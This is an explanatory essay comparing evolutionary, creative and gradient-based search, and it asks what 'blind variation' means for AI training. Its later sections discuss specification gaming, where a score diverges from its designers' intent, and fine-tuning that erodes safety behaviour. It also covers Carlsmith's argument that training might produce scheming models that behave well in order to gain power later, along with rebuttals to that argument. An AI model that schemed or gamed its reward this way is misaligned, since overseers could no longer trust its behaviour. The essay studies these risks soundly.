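Gabora (2005), in *Creative Thought as a nonDarwinian Evolutionary Process*, raised a separate objection, about selection. Natural selection works on rivals that face the same conditions, such as black and pale moths on black trees. Gabora argued that thoughts don't compete this way, because each thought changes the standard for judging the next.

Picasso made 45 numbered and dated sketches for *Guernica*. One that he didn't use shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. Gabora argued that drawing it changed his conception of the whole painting, so he judged the next sketch by a different standard. In her view, the sketches were stages in the development of one idea rather than rival variants. Simonton replied that Picasso kept his earlier sketches and could still choose among them. Gabora answered that Picasso would have seen an old sketch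 differently when he came back to it.

Both may be right about Picasso, but her conclusion doesn't follow. If he compared two sketches side by side and chose one, he could judge both by the same standard, even if that standard had changed since the week before. Gabora also accepts that the conditions of selection in biology always change somewhat, and even Kronfeldner describes trying one idea after another until one holds up as "evidently a selection process". The objection is more convincing as a warning against treating the 45 sketches as 45 independent trials, since each sketch depended partly on the ones before it.

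### The Luria and Delbrück experiment

Biologists had a similar dispute about bacteria, and Luria and Delbrück found a way to test it in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943). When a virus attacks a cloudy culture of bacteria, it kills almost all of them and the liquid clears. Hours later the liquid often turns cloudy again, as a few resistant bacteria multiply. The dispute was over whether the virus had made these bacteria resistant or they had been resistant before it arrived. Testing the survivors couldn't settle this, because they and their descendants would be resistant in either case.

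The two explanations predict different patterns across separate cultures. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of surviving, and similar cultures would have similar numbers of survivors. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) would be about equal to the mean.

If resistance came from mutations during growth, the number of resistant bacteria in a culture would depend heavily on when each mutation happened. A bacterium that mutated ten generations before the virus arrived would have about a thousand resistant descendants, while one that mutated in the last generation would have hardly any. Most cultures would therefore contain few resistant bacteria, and an occasional one would contain a great many. Luria and Delbrück compared this pattern to the payouts of a slot machine.

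They grew each culture from at most 500 bacteria, so that the starting bacteria were very unlikely to include a resistant one. In one experiment, samples from nine cultures produced 10, 18, 125, 10, 14, 27, 3, 17 and 17 resistant colonies, with a mean of 26.8 and a variance of 1,217. To check that their counting method wasn't causing the differences, they also took ten samples from a single culture. The counts from those samples had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, about what random sampling would produce.

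The bacteria had evidently become resistant before they met the virus. In all but one experiment, though, the counts varied even more than Luria and Delbrück had calculated from the mutation theory. They attributed part of the excess to unusually early mutations. Because the virus killed so quickly, the experiment also couldn't rule out a slower kind of directed mutation. Biologists later debated apparent cases of directed mutation under stress, and Kronfeldner reports that the consensus is that they have other explanations.

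### A test for other searches

Luria and Delbrück asked, in effect, whether useful variants appear before the conditions that favour them. Other searches can be tested in a similar way, by changing what is rewarded and checking whether the search proposes different candidates before it receives any reward. This general test is this report's extension of the idea and appears in neither Luria and Delbrück nor Kronfeldner.

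Suppose two chefs who trained in the same kitchen each have to suggest a dish, one for a customer who loves salt and the other for a customer who must avoid it. If their first suggestions differ in the right direction before either customer has tasted anything, the customers' requirements have influenced variation, so there is coupling. If both suggest the same salty dishes, their training has constrained their suggestions and there is no sign of coupling. Most people would adjust to a requirement they had heard and understood, which is a good reason to think human problem solving is usually guided. Lottery players would show no coupling, since changing the winning numbers wouldn't change which tickets they had bought.

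The comparison has to stop at the first reward, because even an undirected search will propose different candidates once selection has begun. In Nanay's example of the growing animals, selection shifts later generations upwards although every mutation is accidental. The candidates also have to change towards what the new reward favours, because some changes have no direction. For example, stress might increase every kind of mutation, useful or not.

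Coupling doesn't guarantee success. A chef who knows to avoid salt can still invent a terrible dish, so his idea is guided but unjustified. Coupling to one requirement also doesn't imply coupling to another, since the chef may not know that the customer hates fish. This matters when a score doesn't match its designers' intentions. The developers of the CoastRunners program could have changed the points for hitting targets while still wanting a race, or kept the points and wanted something else. Changing the score and the intention separately would show which of them, if either, influenced what the program tried.

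## The view that guidance comes in degrees

Stein and Lipton concede that chance alone can't explain where guesses come from. They joke that if scientists guessed at random, it would be a miracle that an astronomer's new hypothesis is usually about asteroids and not steroids. They still defend Campbell by developing his argument that the knowledge directing a guess comes from earlier trials.

### Guesses that build on earlier guesses

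They draw on a problem from biology. A wing depends on many genes, and the chance of all the necessary mutations happening together is practically zero. Biologists answer that simpler structures came first and were useful for something else. A half-wing, for instance, may have helped an animal trap insects. Biologists call such a structure a preadaptation, although nothing in the process anticipates the later use.

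Stein and Lipton think that heuristics, or rules of thumb, play the same role in thought. Some are very general, such as the rule that a hypothesis should be testable. Others are specific to one field, such as a preference for changing an old theory as little as the data allow. Scientists also copy model solutions, which the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called exemplars. An exemplar is probably the closest match to a half-wing, because it is an old solution put to a new use.

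Rules can rest on other rules. A person who has lost their keys tries their coat pocket first because they often leave them there. That rule rests on a broader one, that lost things tend to be where people usually leave them, which in turn rests on the expectation that the future will resemble the past. The chain has to stop somewhere, and Stein and Lipton say it stops either at something innate or at a blind guess that happened to work.

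They limit their claim to acquired rules and argue that most rules are acquired, since many apply to a single field and change much faster than genes do. They refuse to add that natural selection produced the innate rules blindly, which would make everything blind in the end, because the theory would then be true even of creatures that were born with all their beliefs and never guessed at anything.

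This is a good argument that the rules aren't innate, but it doesn't show that they began as blind guesses. For that, Stein and Lipton rely on Kuhn's account of scientific crises, in which scientists give up their old exemplars and have to look for new ones largely without guidance. But they still have some guidance. A physicist whose theory has just collapsed still has mathematics, instruments and a list of results that any new theory must explain.

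Stein and Lipton's answer to their critics also has a gap. They say that variation and selection need not be coupled, because past data shape the heuristics, which then restrict the next guess. Thagard had objected that theories, unlike genes, have people trying to improve them. Stein and Lipton reply that an intention can affect variation only by restricting it, so it is just another heuristic.

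But suppose the person with the lost keys loses an umbrella instead. The same rule now sends them to the hall stand. The rule is left over from the past, but the guess depends on what they are looking for today. A half-wing doesn't adjust like this, since it makes the same later structures possible whatever the animal currently needs. So Stein and Lipton reasonably explain where guidance comes from, but they concede that it is real, and their comparison with the half-wing leaves out how it responds to the present problem. *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* reaches a compatible conclusion, that blind variation and selective retention is unobjectionable as an abstract principle but not enough to explain the detailed causes of cultural change.

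### Dietrich's scale of sightedness

The psychologist Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, treats guidance as a matter of degree and places evolution, invention and learning on one scale. The scale measures "sightedness", which is how much access the thing that is changing has to the standards that will decide its success. Simonton calculates his own version of sightedness as s = puv, but Dietrich offers no formula. He labels the ends of the scale 0 and 100 percent without explaining how to measure anything in between, so the scale is best understood as a way of ordering cases.

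Evolution is at zero, because mutations are undirected.

Dietrich puts learning at 100 percent guidance and explains this by comparing two rock climbers. The first climber up a new cliff has to find a route by trial and error. The second has a rope hanging from the top and can follow the first climber's route. A learner is like the second climber, because somebody has already solved the problem and the solution can guide the learner. A child learning its first language, for example, is guided by the speech of people who already know it. In Dietrich's view, learning only moves this information from the child's surroundings into the child's brain.

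Much of his account comes from research on movement. When a person reaches for a cup of coffee, the brain works backwards from the goal to the movements that would achieve it, and predicts what those movements will feel like. It uses the difference between the prediction and the goal to correct the movement, often before sensory feedback arrives.

Invention falls between blind and fully guided search. The inventor has no existing solution to follow but isn't completely ignorant either. Dietrich proposes that the brain guesses what a solution would look like and then steers towards the guess, using the same machinery that it uses to reach for a cup. He compares the guess to a flare that lets a traveller at night see a mountain range ahead and rule out that direction without walking there.

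People use the guessed target both to come up with ideas and to judge them. Dietrich and Haider (2017) point out in *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* that when people try an idea in their heads, they can't test it against the real world, so they have to imagine the standard as well as the idea. Using the same guess for both is efficient, but a mistaken target can lead someone to think of bad ideas and then approve of them.

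Sightedness also rises as people learn more about a field. Dietrich thinks that physicists were nearly blind around 1900, when the old theory had failed and nothing had replaced it. Chemists were in a much better position after Mendeleev's periodic table, which showed them what sort of elements were missing. Dietrich's example is Marie Curie's discovery of polonium and radium, though this slightly overstates the table's role, because Curie was following up an ore that was more radioactive than its uranium could explain. The general point still seems right, and it means that human creativity doesn't have a single degree of blindness.

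### What guidance adds

Guidance makes a search faster because the search can skip candidates that look hopeless. Dietrich thinks this partly explains why culture changes so much faster than species do.

Dietrich also thinks that guidance makes possible some designs that evolution could never reach. A stone arch can't stand until the last stone is in place, so builders support the stones with a wooden frame that has no use once the arch is complete. Nobody would build the frame without having the finished arch in mind. People can similarly hold on to half an idea that doesn't work yet because they can see what it might become. Evolution can't do this, according to Dietrich, because every intermediate form has to survive in its own right.

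Gabora and Kauffman (2016), in *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity*, objected to this claim when it appeared in the first version of the theory. They point out that evolution doesn't require an immediate benefit. Variants that make no difference to survival can spread by chance, and in small populations even harmful ones can become universal. Genetic algorithms, computer programs that imitate mutation and selection, are particularly good at getting from a decent solution to a better one by way of a worse one. Dietrich repeated the claim in 2025 without answering their objection.

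They are right that he overstates the difference between evolution and a builder, but there still is one. A slightly harmful variant can last long enough for a better one to descend from it, whereas a fatal one leaves no descendants. Even when a harmful variant does last, it does so by luck, because the later advantage doesn't make it more likely to survive. A builder, by contrast, puts up a supporting frame because he intends to build the arch.

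Gabora and Kauffman object more generally that guidance leaves less for selection to explain. They imagine someone with thirty ideas, ten each of types A, B and C. Darwinian selection would change the proportions over several rounds, perhaps through fifteen, five and ten, until only type A was left. If the person's knowledge had instead led them to produce twenty-eight ideas of type A at the start, the result would look much the same, but selection would have contributed very little to it.

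This is a strong argument against calling a heavily guided process Darwinian. Dietrich treats the label as a matter of taste that depends on whether someone prefers to lump similar things together or split them apart. The argument has less force when guidance is weak. If only three ideas in thirty are any good, finding them still depends mostly on selection.

### Why Bayesian updating doesn't settle the matter

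Dietrich often describes guided search as Bayesian, meaning that the brain holds several possibilities with different probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. That sounds like the opposite of blind evolution. But *Evolution in mind* (2017) describes a mathematical equivalence between Bayesian inference and certain kinds of evolutionary change. In the simplest case, with selection and no mutation, both follow the same rule:

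new share = old share × fit ÷ average fit

For a mechanic with three explanations for a rattle, "share" is the probability of each explanation, and "fit" is how likely the latest observation would be if that explanation were true. For a population with three types of moth, "share" is each type's proportion of the population, and "fit" is the fraction of that type that survives to reproduce.

| Explanation, or type of moth | Old share | Fit | New share |
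|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.1 | 22% |
| Second | 30% | 0.2 | 26% |
| Third | 20% | 0.6 | 52% |

For both the mechanic and the moths, the average fit is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.23, so the third share becomes 0.12 ÷ 0.23, or about 52 percent.

Neither calculation produces a fourth candidate. This kind of updating selects among existing possibilities, so it can't show that variation is guided. Guided variation would require the mechanic's evidence to affect which new explanations come to mind, as it surely does in practice. Dietrich needs his guessed targets to have this effect, but the Bayesian part of the theory doesn't explain how the brain comes up with a good target. Gabora and Kauffman made the related complaint that the original proposal was too sketchy to evaluate.

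### Which target a learner can see

Gabora and Kauffman also question the fully sighted end of the scale. A process can guarantee improvements only if the standard for what counts as better is fixed, but they argue that a variant's value depends on its circumstances and that nobody can list in advance all the uses an idea might have. Their objection was to Dietrich and Haider's description of Lamarckian evolution, but it also applies to learning, because Dietrich now puts learning in the same place on the scale.

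Suppose a call centre manager pays a new employee a bonus for the number of calls completed each hour, and a screen shows the count. Within a few weeks, the employee learns to get rid of customers with complicated problems. The manager wanted those problems solved, but the bonus depends only on the count. By Dietrich's definition, the employee's learning is fully sighted because the employee can see the standard that corrects it. The employee may well know what the manager wants, but can't learn it from the screen, which would show the same number whether the customers were happy or furious.

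A learner can also see a score without knowing how to raise it. If a hand reaching for a cup lands too far left, it should move right. But an employee can't tell from a count of nine calls what to change, and has to try talking faster or skipping the greeting to see what happens to the number. Dietrich treats both cases as learning, since he draws on studies of reward as well as movement, but only the first is much like following a rope. The second still involves trial and error, which is why Barto called reinforcement learning "selectional".

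Dietrich's scale doesn't easily fit the CoastRunners boat for a similar reason. He says learning always takes place where somebody has already mastered the problem. The game's scoring rule provided a standard before training began, but no solution was available, because nobody had worked out that circling would score well.

Dietrich puts deep learning, including large language models, at the fully sighted end, and says that these models generate text without any variation or selection. This seems wrong for reinforcement learning, which depends on both. It fits pretraining better, but the correction in pretraining contains only the next word, so a model that perfectly predicts a false passage still meets its training objective.

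### What the three camps accept, and what to ask about AI

Defenders of blind variation, their critics and those who think guidance comes in degrees now agree on most of the facts. People can't be sure that a really new idea will work, so they have to test it. What they already know makes useful ideas more likely to occur to them, and much of that knowledge came from earlier successes and failures. Dietrich goes further, saying that all parties agree on a partly sighted process of variation and selection. That overstates the agreement, given Gabora and Kauffman's objections. Nobody has established how blind the earliest guesses were.

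Whether AI training counts as "blind" matters less than the answers to three more specific questions. One is whether the search is more likely to propose candidates that would succeed, before anything has scored them. If it isn't, any improvement has to come from selection among the candidates it proposes.

Guidance also varies in how far ahead it reaches. A search might respond only to whether the next small change helps, or it might accept a change that makes things worse now for the sake of a gain several steps later, as the builder does with the wooden frame. This difference matters for predicting the results, because a search that looks further ahead can reach solutions whose early stages appear useless.

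The last question is whether the influence comes from the score or from the goal the designers had in mind. The two can be hard to tell apart when the same behaviour serves both, as it did at the call centre for customers with simple problems. On complicated calls, hanging up improves the score but defeats the goal, so a search guided only by the score will get better and better at it.

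## What a gradient tells the training process, and what it leaves out

For gradient descent, the answers to all three questions start from the rule that produces every change to the model:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Subtracting each slope in the gradient from its parameter moves that parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers choose the step size, also called the learning rate.

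Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, and its loss is

L = (a − 3)² + 10(b + 1)²

The loss is zero at a = 3 and b = −1, and higher everywhere else. If training starts with both parameters at 0, the loss is 9 + 10 = 19. The slope for a is 2(a − 3) = −6, and the slope for b is 20(b + 1) = 20. With a step size of 0.01, a rises to 0.06 and b falls to −0.2. The loss is now 2.94² + 10 × 0.8², or about 15.04.

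The slopes at the old point also predicted the improvement fairly well. If they had stayed constant along the way, the loss would have fallen by 0.01 × (6² + 20²) = 4.36. It actually fell by 3.96.

The forecast gets worse as the step gets longer. With a step size of 0.2, b would overshoot its best value and land at −4, and the loss would rise to 93.24. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) shows that a constant step size works if it stays below a limit that depends on how quickly the slopes change. That limit is 0.1 for this loss, but for a real network it is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

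Even a good step doesn't point straight at the solution. Here *a* starts three times as far from its solution value as *b* does, but the first step moves *b* more than three times as far as it moves *a*, because the loss is much steeper in *b*.

### How backpropagation finds every slope

Backpropagation finds the slopes for all of a large language model's parameters with one pass forwards through the calculation and one pass backwards. Finding them by nudging each parameter in turn and running the model again would take billions of runs for a single step, because the model has billions of parameters.

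Imagine a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then multiplies the result by another. With an input of 2 and weights of 3 and 0.5, it calculates 6 and then 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4.

The backward pass starts from the loss. Its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The second weight multiplies 6, so its slope is −4 × 6 = −24. The intermediate value, 6, affects the output through a weight of 0.5, so its slope is −4 × 0.5 = −2. The first weight multiplies the input of 2, so its slope is −2 × 2 = −4. Each calculation reuses the result from the stage after it, so the backward pass doesn't have to start again from the loss for each weight.

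The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) notes that working forwards instead would need a separate pass for every parameter. Working backwards takes more memory, because the computer has to keep intermediate results like the 6 until the backward pass reaches them. According to Ye, calculating a full gradient takes about four or five times as long as calculating the loss once, however many parameters there are.

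A gradient provides a lot of information for the compute it takes. *Frozen algorithms* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021), a review of how brains learn, compares a tennis player who only gets a mark out of ten for each serve with one who also learns which parts of the serve affected the mark. Backpropagation supplies that extra detail for every parameter in the model.

### What random batches add

The full loss is an average over all the training examples, and calculating its gradient at every step would be too slow. Developers instead estimate the gradient from a random batch of examples, which is why people call the method stochastic gradient descent. The estimate usually differs a little from the full gradient, but the errors average to zero over all possible batches.

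Ye gives a simple example of when the errors from small batches matter. In a version with five training examples and one parameter, the examples have their lowest losses at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the best compromise is 0. If the parameter starts at 3, all five examples would move it down, so a step based on any one of them helps. At 0.2, the average slope still moves the parameter towards 0, but two of the five examples would move it the wrong way. Small batches therefore do little harm at the start of training and more near the end.

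This noise is the closest thing in ordinary gradient descent to undirected variation, because the errors in a batch gradient don't favour changes that would lower the full loss. But the noise can still bias training in a particular direction. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that when training goes through the data in shuffled batches, the average path follows a slightly different loss, with an added penalty for large batch gradients.

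The effect may matter less for language models. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) found that the noise gives no such advantage when a model sees each example only once. Reducing the noise in a noisy run quickly brought its loss to the same curve as the less noisy runs. Pretraining on a very large body of text is closer to this setting than to repeated passes over a small dataset, so the noise from its batches probably adds random variation to the path of training more than it changes the path's direction.

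### How a random step compares

A much simpler search would change all the parameters at random, measure the loss, and either keep the change or reverse it. For very small steps, half of all directions reduce the loss, so this would make some progress in a model of any size. But it would be slow, because nearly all of a random step is perpendicular to the gradient and barely changes the loss.

Alignment measures how much of a step goes the right way. It is 1 for a step straight along the direction of steepest descent and 0 for a step at right angles to it. For a random step in d dimensions, kept or reversed so that it goes downhill, Raman and O'Leary's calculation gives a typical alignment of about

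√(2 / (πd))

That is 0.08 for a hundred parameters and 0.0008 for a million. A short random step in a million-parameter model therefore lowers the loss less than a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length. Even if the gradient step takes five times as much computation, it lowers the loss about 250 times as much per unit of computation.

The sideways movement can also make performance worse. Raman and O'Leary point out that random changes to a partly trained network do so on average, because the loss curves upwards around the current point. The random search therefore also has to take shorter steps.

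However, the figure of 0.0008 exaggerates the gap if only a few directions matter. Suppose the loss of the million-parameter model depends on just 100 combinations of parameters and is flat in every other direction. Most of a random step then has no effect on the loss, so random search can take steps a hundred times longer. Within those 100 directions, a random step's typical alignment with the gradient is 0.08.

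Trained language models seem to be partly like this. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task, works about as well when it can change only a small number of combinations of parameters. In a pretraining example from *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), making the batches sixteen times larger partway through left a gap in the loss. Keeping small-batch updates in only the most sharply curved 0.001 percent of directions closed up to 59.5 percent of that gap, while keeping them in an equal number of random directions barely helped.

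In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) dropped the gradient entirely. They created up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, each with a different random change to its parameters, kept the 50 that did best on a task, and let those vote on the answers. This mostly matched or beat standard training methods. On a set of school mathematics problems, though, 19 percentage points of the gain came from just putting answers in the required format, and about 12 came from solving problems the original model had got wrong.

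The method achieved almost nothing on models without pretraining and failed on a very small pretrained model. Random guessing can evidently work once a model is in a good region, but a more efficient method has to get it there first.

### When random mutations follow the gradient

A long series of small random steps can follow almost the same path as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* for a simple kind of neuroevolution, which trains a neural network by mutation and selection.

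The procedure adds small random numbers to all the parameters at once and measures the loss again. It keeps the mutation if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen, the strict version rejects the mutation, while a more lenient version sometimes keeps it, with a probability that falls as the rise gets larger. Mutations that point partly downhill are kept more often, and their components perpendicular to the gradient cancel out over time.

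With the lenient rule, the average path matches that of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of the change to each parameter and β measures how strongly the rule penalises a rise in the loss. With the strict rule, the path still follows the direction of steepest descent, but its speed does not depend on how steep the slope is.

The strict version also fits the arithmetic for a single random step. In a network with d parameters, a mutation has a length of about σ√d, and the average progress per mutation is σ/√(2π). Progress divided by length is exactly half of √(2/(πd)), because selection discards about half the mutations.

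The proof establishes an exact match only as the mutations shrink towards zero. A single run follows the gradient with random noise added, so recovering the smooth path requires averaging over many runs. The loss must also be a fixed function of the parameters. More elaborate evolutionary methods, in which networks exchange information or change their structure, don't reduce to plain gradient descent.

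Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on small networks that learned a sine curve. With a 90-parameter network, individual runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. With a deeper network of 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs produced essentially the same network as gradient descent. Under the lenient rule, single runs looked very little like gradient descent, although their average still roughly matched it.

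The follow-up paper *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2022) used the strict rule to train a 13,002-parameter network to recognise handwritten digits. The network reached about 95 percent accuracy, against 96 percent for gradient descent. On the sine curve, the share of mutations that survived fell only about tenfold when the network grew ten-thousandfold, but it fell much more sharply as the loss got low. Gradient methods were considerably faster for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

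In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) extended the connection to searches that try many random changes and take the best. They proved that the average update approaches that of stochastic gradient descent if the loss is smooth, the steps are tiny and the number of tries grows without limit. Evolution strategies instead average random changes according to their scores. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that this average also converges to the gradient when the changes are small enough. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that the average can improve a language model even when all 30 altered copies are worse than the original.

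Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from physics, so their proof has little bearing on real populations. He starts instead from the theory of asexual populations and shows that stochastic gradient descent can faithfully simulate evolution if it includes the right kind of random drift. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, needs a small change to its formula to do the same.

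These results make it harder to infer much from calling a search "blind". In Whitelam's procedure, the loss doesn't influence which mutations arise, so the variation is undirected in the biologist's sense, whereas gradient descent uses the loss to choose each change. For small enough steps, both still follow the same path on average, so they differ mainly in how much computation that takes.

### Lower points beyond the next hill

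Following the slope downhill doesn't always lead to the lowest point. Take a loss with a single parameter x:

f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x

This curve has two valleys with a hill between them. At x = 0.5 the loss is about 0.71 and the slope is −1.2, so gradient descent increases x. With small steps it settles near x = 0.96, where the loss is about 0.29. The other valley is deeper, with a loss of about −0.31 near x = −1.04, but gradient descent never reaches it because it would have to cross the hill, which peaks near x = 0.08 at a loss of about 1.01.

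If training had started at x = 0, the same rule would have led it to the deeper valley instead. Making that valley ten times deeper would not change any step of the run that started at 0.5, as long as the curve on that run's side of the hill stayed the same.

Small mutations under the strict rule would get stuck in the same place, since every small move out of the valley raises the loss. A large mutation could escape. From x = 0.96, a leftward jump of between about 1.5 and 2.3 would reach a lower loss, and selection would keep it. This is one way that selection with large mutations differs from gradient descent.

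Ye's general guarantee for gradient descent is only that, with suitable step sizes, the slopes shrink towards zero. Training therefore approaches a point where the ground is level, which may not be the lowest point. A curve with one parameter probably exaggerates the danger of getting stuck, because a large model has many other directions in which to leave a valley, but training still has only local slopes to follow.

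### Behaviour that the loss does not measure

Some of the gradient's omissions have nothing to do with hills. Imagine a model that predicts y from x using the formula

y = cx + (1 − c)x²

where c is the only parameter. The training data contain two examples: when x is 0, y is 0, and when x is 1, y is 1. Every value of c fits both examples perfectly, so the loss is zero and the slope for c is zero too. But when x is 3, the model predicts 3 if c is 1 and 9 if c is 0. Training can't choose between them, because neither the loss nor its gradient contains anything about x = 3.

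A model that improves on its training data often improves on similar new data too. Whether it does depends on how the new inputs resemble the old ones and on how the model is built. The gradient alone doesn't show whether the improvement will carry over.

Training can change behaviour that the loss doesn't measure, because the same parameters affect many behaviours. A step that improves one can damage another. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) examines this for fine-tuning and safety. If a model's safe behaviour depends on a small set of directions among its parameters, fine-tuning that moved in random directions would almost never disturb that set very much. Real fine-tuning systematically disturbs it more than this predicts. A loss that carries no information about safety can therefore still produce steps that affect safety, and those steps are more worrying than random ones would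 be.

A gradient can leave out the designers' intentions, just as the call centre's count left out customers' satisfaction. Suppose a company wants to find good workers and trains a model to predict which past applicants its managers hired. If the managers undervalued people who had changed careers, even a perfectly accurate gradient will train the model to undervalue them too.

### Which meanings of "blind" apply

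Gradient descent chooses each batch at random, but the update rule then determines the step, so the process is not random in the sense of making every change equally likely. Whether the step is undirected or unjustified depends on what counts as success.

| What counts as success | Undirected? | Unjustified? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower loss after a small step | No | Only slightly |
| The lowest loss anywhere | Mostly | Yes |
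| An intention that the loss leaves out | Yes | Yes |

The test with the two chefs, applied to the two-parameter example, illustrates the first and last rows. If we change the loss so that the best value of a is −3 instead of 3, the slope for a at the starting point changes from −6 to 6. The first step then goes the other way, before anyone has measured the loss at a new point, which shows coupling to the loss. If we keep the original loss but the designers really wanted a to be −3, the first step and every later one are the same as before.

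A small step is slightly unjustified because the batch may be unrepresentative or the step may be too long. Otherwise, the slopes give strong reason to expect the loss to fall, so in Simonton's terms the search has high foreknowledge of its next step. The second row is different because the slopes give no reason to believe that the valley ahead is the deepest one. The word "mostly" is there because going downhill sometimes does lead to the lowest point.

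The last row covers only what the loss leaves out. Developers can put part of an intention into training by choosing better examples or adding a penalty to the loss, and the gradient will then reflect that part. In reinforcement learning, the gradient also depends on which answers the model sampled.

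## Whether following a gradient changes which solution is found

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the resulting models can behave differently on inputs the data don't cover. If the search method mainly determines which solution training reaches, then it matters a great deal that gradient descent is guided and biological mutation isn't. If the network's structure and the data mainly determine the solution, a blind search would tend to reach much the same one, only more slowly.

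People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years over a version of this question, because many of them see human evolution as a warning about what training might produce.

### The comparison with human evolution

Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves, yet few people make spreading their genes their main goal. A taste for sweetness probably helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, but people now satisfy it with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an analogy to warn that training a model for one objective could produce a model that pursues another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also rely on this analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

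Soares had used evolution to argue that AI abilities might suddenly surge, which he called a "sharp left turn". Pope (2023) summarizes the argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* before disputing it. Evolution produced brains that learn much faster than genes change, and human abilities then grew rapidly within a tiny part of evolutionary time. Gradient descent might likewise produce something inside a model that gains abilities much faster than training can add them. Soares feared that whatever had made the model's behaviour acceptable would not keep up with those abilities.

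Pope answers that the surge in human abilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Selection acts on genes, and genes only set up a brain that then does its own learning. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could teach their children much of what they knew, learning accumulated across generations and human abilities grew rapidly. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself and keeps the result of every step, so there is no similar loss of learning for a model to overcome.

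Critics replied that many animals also learn from their parents, and that almost no historical comparison would hold if the mechanisms had to match exactly. Pope still seems right that the mechanism matters when the claim is about speed. But his contrast is less sharp for current language models, because what a model works out during a task is lost afterwards unless someone saves it or trains on it.

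Human evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce a mind with a different goal, but we can't tell from one example how often this happens. Pope's side can point out that training is far more direct than evolution. If a model gives a rude answer, a single gradient step can make that answer less likely. Selection can't adjust a particular habit in a particular brain, because it only changes how common certain genes are in later generations. People alive today have also been learning in the modern world since birth, so they aren't much like a finished model that meets unfamiliar inputs.

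However, directness helps only with behaviour that comes up in training and affects the loss. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since either aim would feed it equally well where most black dots are flies. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that there is no precise hidden aim, and that evolution and gradient descent only have to produce the right behaviour in likely situations. That is reasonable for a frog that stays in its pond. But in a place full of black dots that aren't flies, a frog that snaps at dots will go hungry, however we describe its aims. A more accurate gradient wouldn't have prevented this, because in the pond that frog would have had the same loss as one that snaps only at flies.

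Whitelam and colleagues proved that small undirected mutations can follow the gradient on average. Blindness therefore matters less than two other differences between evolution and training. Selection adjusts genes while training adjusts the mind itself, and developers can choose what the loss measures.

### Counting the possible solutions

A different argument predicts the result of training by counting the possible solutions of each kind. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* applies it to schemers, meaning models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because getting through training would help with nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce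 one. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which the possibility deserves substantial weight because there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A network that generalises has to give particular answers on new inputs, whereas a network that has only memorised its training data can give any answers. There are therefore more possible memorisers, so by the reasoning they parody, training should nearly always produce one, but it doesn't. In one experiment they cite, a network was trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of answer tables that get those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of the tables are useless for the remaining problems, yet the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

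The useless solutions can be found in practice. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on everything else. The networks were nearly perfect in training but got less than 53 percent right on new data, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 percent, even though many of the bad networks lay nearby in parameter space.

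Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities fails because it treats them all as equally likely, and because the answer depends on how we divide them up. For example, any event either happens or doesn't, but that doesn't make its probability 50 percent. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent.

Hubinger replied in the comments that the parody should count parameter settings, not answer tables, because training searches over settings. Many more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so if we count settings, we should expect networks to generalise, as they do.

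### Why random settings favour simple rules

Suppose a network has ten weights, each set to −1, 0 or 1, which gives 59,049 possible settings. A simple rule requires particular values for only four of the weights, including a zero that disconnects the other six. Those six can then take any values without changing the output, so 3⁶, or 729, settings produce the simple rule. A complicated rule that uses all ten weights is produced by only one setting.

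A complicated rule can still be the more likely result if there are enough of them. Suppose the simple rule is correct but the training data also fit 2,000 complicated ones. If we pick a setting at random from those that fit, it will follow the simple rule only 27 percent of the time. If more data rule out all but 100 of the complicated rules, the figure rises to 88 percent. Researchers call this tendency toward simple rules simplicity bias, and it appears in this example without the use of a gradient.

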